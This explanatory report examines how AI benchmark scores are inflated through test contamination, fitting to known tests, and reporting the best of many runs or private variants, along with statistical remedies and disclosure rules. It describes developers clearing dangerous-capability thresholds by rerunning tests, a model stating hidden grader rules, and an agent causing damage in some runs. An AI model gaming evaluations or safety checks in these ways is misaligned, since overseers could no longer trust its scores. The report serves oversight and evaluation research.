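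The lemma describes the worst case. No company would sell a model that fails everywhere outside the test, and customers would soon notice if one did. The lemma shows that a score cannot rule out fitting to a known test, not that developers usually do it. Ordinary statistics gives a more reassuring answer, but it assumes that the model is independent of the test. The 2.2-point margin of error for the virology score depends on the same assumption, so it is meaningless if the developer had the 500 questions while building the model.

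Buchsbaum and colleagues see two ways to restore confidence. The first is for an inspector to check the whole development process and confirm that the manufacturer never tried a solution outside an agreed class. This is similar to the use record described earlier but considerably stricter, and they think it demands too much for contracts and regulation. The second is to keep the test from the model's maker.

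A fresh random test for every model fully prevents developers from preparing for the questions, but somebody has to write and mark new ones each time. An occasional test that everyone takes on the same day takes less work. The College Board tested 1.8 million students in 2017 with only seven versions of its SAT entrance exam. Candidates see the questions too late to prepare for them, and anyone they pass the questions on to will sit a different version.

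Reusing a secret test is cheaper still, but the results leak information, because a developer that submits many models can compare their scores. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose reporting only pass or fail, with some random noise in the verdict, and prove that n questions are then enough to evaluate roughly n² models. The theorem is of limited practical use because, by its formulas, a 90 per cent chance of correct verdicts for all models at least 10 points from the pass mark requires about six million questions.

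### Scores on rewritten and familiar tests

Researchers can estimate how far a test has leaked by comparing a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on new ones of the same kind. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a new set of questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. A model that had memorised the GSM8K questions would do worse on the new ones.

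*MaxxBench* (Lo and Lo, 2026) changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a programming benchmark and updates the solutions to match. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5. The models may have trained on the original tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder. To tell which, testers would need a model of similar ability that had not trained on the originals, which is difficult to find once a benchmark is public.

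More direct evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real faults in public software. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop doing so. It had given GPT-5 up to 15 turns to draw remembered details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

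OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. One task's tests, for instance, fail any solution that does not use a function name the task description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a task, but an equally capable model without that memory probably cannot. If none of the 82 tasks were solvable without such memory, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

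OpenAI found the first signs of contamination in its own model and published them, which counts in favour of self-regulated evaluation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning contained details from the software's release notes. But SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI lost little by abandoning it because its rivals' models were contaminated too.

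Contamination raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated cases from two programming benchmarks and recalculated the results of the ten leading entries on each. Success rates fell by up to 11.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9 per cent on Multi-SWE-bench.

In a study from November 2026, Qin and colleagues tested four public base models, which have been through general training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these appeared in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming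 test, and even copied a spelling mistake. Qin and colleagues counted an item as recited only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every recited item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | GSM8K problems recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
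| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is deliberately harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers. ERNIE's real average is probably between 68.6 and 85.2. A model that produces test items in their original order has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file, but Baidu may have picked up that copy from the web without noticing.

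### What contamination detectors can and cannot show

Exact recitation of text absent from the input is about the strongest evidence that a model has seen the test questions. Even so, Qin and colleagues discounted one benchmark, WinoGrande, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model that has seen one sentence can predict the other. Testers can also check whether the test text is unusually predictable to the model, whether it can finish a question from the first half, or whether it picks the original wording over a paraphrase. These methods are less conclusive, since a model might do well on them because the text is ordinary or the first half gives the rest away.

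Finding that a model reproduces no test items means much less than finding that it reproduces some. Qin and colleagues say that finding none does not show that the training data was free of them. Many models have memorized more than they reproduce, particularly after training as assistants. Comparing a model's training date with the test's publication date is simple, but Rajore and colleagues note that it misses later updates to the model and questions that reached the developer as queries.

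Detectors also miss much of what a developer can do with the test questions. They may catch memorised text, but not forty rounds of tuning instructions or a training method that someone chose because it raised the score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a company could train its model to refuse the 500 questions, and a search for recited answers would not reveal it. An outsider could check for this with a new test, by asking the model other virology questions and seeing whether it answers them.

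Testers can look more specifically for signs that a model knows hidden marking rules. Terminal-Bench is a set of computer tasks with automatic checks that the model does not see. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that in 23.3 per cent of its attempts Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in those checks, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule. A capable model might sometimes guess a hidden rule, but a model that was only guessing would have had no reason to keep following it after the edit.

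### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Developers sometimes have test questions because they paid for them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements. That December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 per cent. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known who was paying for their work.

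According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. This held-out set was still unfinished, so Epoch could not yet use it to check the December score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised for the secrecy and said OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" not to train on the material.

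Commenters on LessWrong told Epoch to get the agreement in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that this would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it. Another commenter thought a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

Some critics worried more about experiments than about training. They pointed out that a company with the problems and answers can test many small experimental models on them, see which changes help and keep those changes. This speeds up development without any problem entering the training data, and a promise not to train on the problems does not forbid it. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further than that promise and said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". One commenter found this believable because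 so little time had passed between the first problems and o3. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access despite the agreement and had no answer by publication. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but would not vouch for it before an independent test.

Epoch's later, much lower score did not settle the matter, because the two tests may have differed in other ways. Comparing a model's scores on the known and held-out problems would be a better check, but still a weak one. With 250 known problems, 50 held-out ones and a true success rate of 25 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. A list of every time OpenAI had run the problems, and on which models, would have answered the critics more directly. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still noted that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of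 the benchmark.

### Knowing the subject of the test

Developers can also fit a test without seeing any of its questions, if they know what kinds of task it contains. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will select tasks and score the results, and a developer then builds the model it expects to score best. The model's benefit to society is u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ), where θ is the model, f(θ) is its performance on task f and μ(f) is that task's real-life importance. The evaluator does not know all the tasks that matter. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can then guarantee the best model for society, because the list may always omit an important task, which the developer then has no reason to train for.

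Truong and colleagues propose drawing tasks at random after the developer has finished the model. Suppose that three skills are equally important and a developer has 90 days for training. If a published test covers two of them, the developer spends 45 days on each. If it thinks that any of the three might come up, it does better to spend 30 days on each. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B × TV(μ, π), where π is the developer's belief about which tasks will come up, TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' performance on any one task.

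The argument depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator can test only two skills goes back to training for two. Repeated testing makes this easier to guess. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, the bound on the loss grows to 4B × kt / (kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound stops being informative once kt reaches a third of N. In the simulation that accompanies the theory, which has 400 tasks and reveals 16 per round, this takes about eight rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round delays this point but makes scores noisier, because the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k.

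Evaluators can keep ahead of developers by adding the kinds of task their tests have been missing. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using the results of 48 AI systems on a harder version of MMLU. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its selection of tasks, but rose and then fell if it did. No real developer took part, and the researchers admit that developers' beliefs are hard to measure. They also expect new tasks to arrive slowly in practice. HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

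The same incentive applies to safety tests, where a company wants to show that its safeguards work. A company that knows its regulator asks only about viruses has a reason to strengthen refusals on that topic first and leave chemistry for later.

### Withheld questions and who holds them

Operators have a few ways to keep developers from fitting their models to the tests. The lightest is to put a unique phrase, called a canary string, in every file of the test, so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training data. OpenAI recommends combining this with password protection. These measures prevent accidental training on the test, provided that developers look for the phrase and copies of the test keep it, but they don't stop someone who wants the questions. Signed no-training agreements target deliberate use, but the FrontierMath dispute suggests that they need to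 cover tuning and choosing between models as well as training, and that the operator needs some way to check compliance.

An institution that withholds the questions relies less on the developer's good faith. The programming benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and its makers compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to make sure they were new. NIST kept its test data for face recognition secret during its evaluations and often afterwards. CAISI also used tests that the developers had not seen to correct the claims for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. But the developer cannot run a withheld test, so the institution has to run it or find somebody who will. If the model is on the developer's servers, the first run exposes the questions. Hardware that hides the test from the developer, which a later section covers, is one way round this.

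The owners of private tests can also have a stake in the results. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on secret tests. Such a company has a motive to choose questions that suit its customers, and outsiders cannot inspect the choice. Bias can arise even if everyone is honest. The paper's simulation used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of expert staff at two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, which were used to train a separate model, and then each judged both trained models on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7 per cent of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1 per cent of the time. The experiment tested matters of taste, so it provides little evidence about multiple-choice tests with fixed answers.

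*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design, meaning what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT works this way. Publishing the design would help outsiders notice if a test was slanted towards a client's strengths, but it would not help them find faults in individual questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, about a year and a half after companies began quoting scores on it. A secret test therefore also needs an auditor who is allowed to read the questions.

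## Repeated runs and reporting the best result

A developer can run a test many times and report only the best score, even when the test questions are secret. That score can mislead even if every run used the right model, unseen questions and correct marking, because scores vary by chance and the best one is probably high partly by luck. The size of the error depends on the number of runs, which the institution usually cannot see.

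### How far chance moves a score

Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of programming questions correctly if it could try an endless supply, and a test draws 500 of them at random. As before, zᵢ is 1 if the model gets question i right and 0 if not. Each zᵢ is 1 with probability p = 0.70, so its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.21. The variances of independent questions add up, which gives the number of correct answers a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

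√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.21/500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 points. About two runs in three will land between 68 and 72 per cent, and about one in twenty will miss 70 by more than 4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that each run draws new questions. Developers often rerun the same ones, which makes the scores vary less. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, ran one agent on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts at each task per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. Over all eight attempts, it never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so only the results on the other 35 varied. The estimated spread between sessions was about 1 percentage point, whereas the formula for 512 independent attempts gives 1.75. Scores from repeated runs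 on the same questions therefore look stable, but they do not show how much the score depends on which questions the test contains.

Even a small spread between runs matters when two agents have similar scores. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a tester needs nine runs of each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). The number of runs per agent is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation and Δ the difference. A 2-point lead from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

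### The best of twenty equal variants

Now suppose the developer has 20 variants of its programming model, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and tests each one on 500 questions. The scores will average about 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score should be about 1.87 × 2.05 ≈ 3.8 points too high. The developer reports nearly 74 per cent for a model that is no better than the other 19. This effect is called the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for it in benchmarking.

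Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two variants. The score of variant v can then be written as

p + SE × (√ρ F + √(1 − ρ) εᵥ),

where SE is the standard error, F is the luck that all the variants share, such as an easy set of questions, and εᵥ is the luck of variant v alone. F and εᵥ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Picking the best variant selects for a high εᵥ but cannot change F, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

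Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation ρ in five variants of a small Qwen model from Alibaba. The typical correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks. But many rankings average the benchmark scores with equal weight, and the correlation for that average was only 0.46. The variants agreed much less on the smaller benchmark, which had under 9 per cent of the questions but contributed about 91 per cent of the variance of the average. The correlation also depends on what counts as a random draw. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

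The table shows the expected gain from picking the best of several equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent and tested on 500 questions.

| Variants tested | Independent variants | ρ = 0.46 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 3.8 points | 1.6 points |

The gain grows slowly as variants are added, so a developer gets most of it from the first few. If the variants differ in quality, the one with the top score is probably better than the average variant, and part of its lead is real. An outsider who sees only the top score cannot tell how large that part is.

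### When a low score is the good news

On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from the lowest score. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on 20 per cent or more of a set of hacking tasks. The model's true success rate is 22 per cent, and the test has 100 tasks. The developer reports a result under the limit if the model succeeds on 19 tasks or fewer. The exact binomial probability of this is

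P(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.22ʲ × 0.78¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.28, summed over j from 0 to 19,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of 100. A single run therefore clears a model that should have failed more than a quarter of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run clears the model is 1 − (1 − 0.28)⁵ ≈ 0.80. With ten runs it is 0.96.

These figures assume that the model has a 22 per cent chance of success on every task, that success on one task does not affect the others, and that the five runs are independent, which in practice means new tasks each time. If the developer reuses the same 100 tasks and only a third of the variance comes from luck in the attempts, as for the coding agent above, the chance over five runs falls to about 0.55, which is still about twice the chance for one run.

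A developer can select the best of several runs without intending to, by stopping at the first result under the limit. A team that sees 23 successes may suspect a fault in the set-up, fix something and try again, but it has no such reason to look for faults if it sees 18.

Small numbers of runs are even less informative when harms are rare. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 business-software tasks and counted how often the agent did damage. On one task it did so in 5 of 32 runs, so an audit with a single run would miss the problem about 84 per cent of the time. On several others it did no damage in eight runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of zero to 37 per cent for the chance of damage. Even if the chance were 37 per cent, eight runs without damage would occur about one time in forty.

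Larger tests can show that a model's rate of harmful answers is below a useful limit, provided that the developer ran them only once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes this from showing that one model is safer than another, which is much harder. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of prompts, common safety tests have only a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate, and an 80 per cent chance takes about 3,700 prompts per model. By contrast, a run with no harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, rules out a rate above about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A model with that rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of a clean result in a single run. If the developer tried 20 fresh sets of 520 prompts, the chance of at least one clean run to report would be about 64 per cent.

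### When each run guides the next

Selection does more harm when the developer uses each score to build the next variant than when it chooses among variants made without looking at the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) compares the two cases for competitions in which participants submit answers and see their scores. If the k submissions are fixed in advance, the probability that any of their scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), so the largest error grows only like √(log k / n). If participants may use earlier scores to choose later submissions, that guarantee fails, and the error can grow like √(k / n).

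Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits k random answer sheets and keeps those that score at least 50 per cent. The attacker then makes a final sheet that gives, for each question, the most common answer among the kept sheets. On average, the kept sheets are right slightly more often than wrong, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives expected scores on a 500-question test, calculated with a normal approximation. The attacker's true accuracy is 50 per cent throughout.

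| Answer sheets submitted | Score of the luckiest single sheet | Score of the combined sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% |

Using total scores as feedback gains no more than picking the luckiest answer sheet when there are 20 sheets, but three times as much when there are 500. The attacker sees only those totals, while a developer testing its own model usually has the answers and can see which questions each version got wrong.

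An ordinary way of working can have the same effect as the attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000 for checking results. Each example had 10,000 features, and the labels to predict were coin tosses, so any method should be right about half the time. The analyst picked the 500 features that seemed most closely related to the labels, used the holdout set to check that each relation was real, and combined them into one predictor. The predictor was over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout set but no better than chance on fresh data. The holdout score was inflated because the same set had been used to choose the features.

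Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, in which an algorithm called Thresholdout controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst proposes a predictor, and the algorithm compares its average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the difference is within a set tolerance, to which the algorithm adds random noise, the analyst gets back only the training score and learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If the difference is larger, the analyst gets the holdout score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. The analyst can test an enormous number of predictors as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63 per cent, although Dwork and colleagues used looser settings there than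 their proof requires.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer arbitrary queries using a test whose size grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of queries. The pass-or-fail scheme of Buchsbaum and colleagues, which checks about n² models with n questions, is therefore close to this limit.

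Blum and Hardt get round this limit by reporting only each participant's best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, scores each new submission and publishes the score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Most submissions therefore yield no new information, and the error grows at most like (log(k) / n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions. Someone with several accounts can weaken this protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the operator has to know who is submitting.

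Repeated testing does not always inflate scores as much as it could in the worst case. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle, which published scores to five decimal places and had no such protection. The public scores differed from those on hidden data by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

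Both algorithms need somebody other than the participant to hold the test and answer the queries. A developer that owns the test could use Thresholdout to answer its own queries, but nothing would stop its staff from looking at the test directly.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from the public ranking on which Meta entered its customised Llama 4 model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines several sources covering about 2 million comparisons, or "battles", between 243 models from 42 providers. The operator removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025. In each battle they asked the anonymous models who had made them, which automatically excludes the vote from the scores.

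"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Companies could test as many variants as the operator allowed and publish only the one they preferred.

Singh and colleagues prove that the expected score of the best of several variants is higher than that of a single variant whenever the scores vary. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclose that their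 dissatisfaction with the ranking's treatment of Cohere's models prompted the study.

LMArena denied favouring anyone in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It objected that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of variance, and estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes gain only about 11 points, which fade as new votes arrive. It attributed the 17-point difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap.

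The overlap does not rebut Singh and colleagues, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting noise. But LMArena has a good point about the size of the gain. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 20 identical models should then gain about 20 points from luck, and less with more votes. A gain of 50 points would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27, most of which must come from real differences between them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, also distinguishes luck from real differences, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

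That defence works if the company releases the variant that won. Meta did not release its winning variant, so testing 27 variants probably helped it more by showing which style voters liked than by giving it 27 chances to get lucky. Private testing also gives a company more of the public's questions, which it can use in training.

LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. If the old votes stay in the average, new votes reduce the lucky gain but do not remove it. A model chosen on 2,000 votes would keep half of its lucky gain after another 2,000.

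### Judging a ranking without knowing the number of variants

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because they could question the anonymous models, which outsiders can rarely do. The usual way to allow for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of tests. Yang and Chen pointed out in September 2026 that outsiders can't make this correction for a public ranking because they don't know how many tests the company ran. Outsiders also don't know how similar the variants are, which affects the right correction.

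Yang and Chen therefore turn the question round and ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. Suppose a company tested k variants and published the best, which leads a rival by a margin M. If none of the variants is truly better than the rival, the probability that M is greater than m is at most

P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))ᵏ].

Scores are in units of their standard error, ρ is the correlation between variants, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. G is the luck that all the margins share, including the rival's luck, and E is the average over G. For a given G, the fraction inside Φ is how much luck of its own a variant needs to reach m, and Φ raised to the power k is the probability that all k variants fall short. Subtracting the average of that probability over G from 1 gives the probability that at least one variant reaches m. For each assumed ρ, Yang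 and Chen find the largest k at which this probability stays below 5 per cent. The result is a curve of k against ρ, which gives no definite answer because ρ remains unknown.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks, using results for 395 models on 28,659 questions. They compared each model with the one ranked just below it. In 391 of the 394 comparisons, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming its developer had tested only one variant. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, and significance requires about 1.64. This is mostly because neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to have close scores.

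Hidden variants can change the conclusion only for the other three comparisons. Yang and Chen took their reference figure of 27 variants from Meta's number in the other ranking, without evidence that these developers had tested that many. The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors, which a single variant would reach by chance about 0.45 per cent of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the lead remains statistically significant for up to 11 hidden variants. The formula above raises that limit to between 13 and 17 for the correlations that Yang and Chen considered typical. For the lead to remain significant with 27 variants, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once the uncertainty in the other inputs is included. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment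 for 27 variants.

The unknown number of variants therefore affected few claims on this leaderboard, and ordinary sampling error undermined most of the rest. But the method's guarantee holds only if the developer fixed its variants before seeing any scores. If it built each variant in response to the last result, the true limit could be much lower.

### Statistical remedies and what they need

The simplest remedy is to choose a variant using one set of questions and report its score on another. The luck that helped it score highest on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the best of 20 equally good variants again has an expected score of 70 per cent, with no correction needed. But the institution has to know that the developer used the second set only once.

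Preregistration, or announcing the analysis in advance, stops a developer from deciding afterwards what counts as the result. The developer states which version it will test, with which settings, how many times, and how the score will determine its decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks companies to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they committed to this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Preregistration is not yet routine in AI. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require it, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers at least ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

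*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to make such a promise hard to evade. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026. They then applied it to six models released after that date, using the first, Grok 4.20, as the main test. They could not have tried the protocol on these models beforehand because they did not yet have access to them. This safeguard does not work for developers, who have their own models for weeks or months before release. A developer could run the test before registering its plan, so the institution needs dated entries for all earlier runs.

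Correcting for the number of runs sets a stricter standard for the best result. In the hacking example, an institution might want no more than a 5 per cent chance of clearing a model exactly at the 20 per cent limit. In a single run of 100 tasks, the model could then succeed on at most 13. For the best of five runs, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent equally among the runs, leaving 1 per cent for each, which lowers the maximum to 10. The model with a true rate of 22 per cent would then pass at least one of the five runs less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent under the original rule.

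The stricter standard also fails many models that are under the limit. A model with a true rate of 15 per cent would show 10 successes or fewer in only about one run in ten, so a developer with a safe model would want a larger test. The correction works only if the developer declares every run. If a developer declares five runs but made 50, a model exactly at the limit has about a 25 per cent chance of being cleared.

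Reporting every run is better still, because the institution can then combine the results instead of penalising the best one. If the developer pools five runs on different tasks, the 22 per cent model has about a 13 per cent chance of falling below the limit. Singh and colleagues want ranking operators to publish all scores permanently, including for private variants, and to limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer chose them before seeing any benchmark results. They add that a declared number does not by itself prove that the developer kept to it.

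All these remedies therefore need a complete use record, because five reported runs look the same whether the developer made five or chose five from 50. The Bonferroni correction does not apply if each result shaped the next attempt, so the record would also have to include the order of the runs and what the developer changed between them.

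## What developers must report and to whom

The remedies for repeated testing work only if the developer tells somebody what it did. In late 2026, how much it must report, and to whom, depends on where it sells its models. The European Union has the most detailed rules and the strongest powers to check compliance. Three American states have passed laws, and most other governments give advice.

Developers publish system cards or model cards when they release a model. Anyone can read and criticise these, but readers have no right to further information. Developers file other reports confidentially with an authority, which may be able to demand more documents or punish omissions. A filing can include information the company would never publish, so it may differ a good deal from the public card.

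### What a useful report contains

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten specialists to identify six kinds of information that readers need to interpret an evaluation. They also ask evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They then scored 20 reports that developers and outside organisations issued on advanced models between 2023 and 2025. A report got 2 for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it.

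| Kind of information | What it would include for the virology test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluated | The testers' knowledge of virology and their track record | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The model version, the purpose of the test and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated | The procedure, and why the score bears on what an amateur could do | 1.15 |
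| Access and resources | Whether the testers had a version without safeguards, and how much time and computing | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | Who chose and paid the testers, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the method, and where readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

The 20 reports gave fairly good accounts of what the testers did but poor accounts of the conditions they worked under. Only three covered how evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those passages were mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Seven stated what access or resources the evaluators had. None gave conditions under which its results would stop being valid.

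The survey measures disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that said there had been no review, and explained why, would have earned full marks on that item. The sample is also small and mixed, but differences between types of organisation cannot explain all the variation, because four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44.

A company could fill in most of such a card honestly and still mislead. None of the six headings asks for the number of runs. That would fall under method, and Staufer and colleagues leave the details of method to the literature on each type of test. They also accept that disclosed information is hard to verify. Their interviews suggest that policymakers have little time for these reports and tend to read them at a high level. An institution that wants to rely on a report needs staff who can read it closely.

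### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce their "systemic risks", large-scale harms that arise from what such models can do. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a developer can meet these obligations. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of large populations, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

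Developers must comply with the Act, but following the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they may show compliance by other means, and models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, under a clause reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

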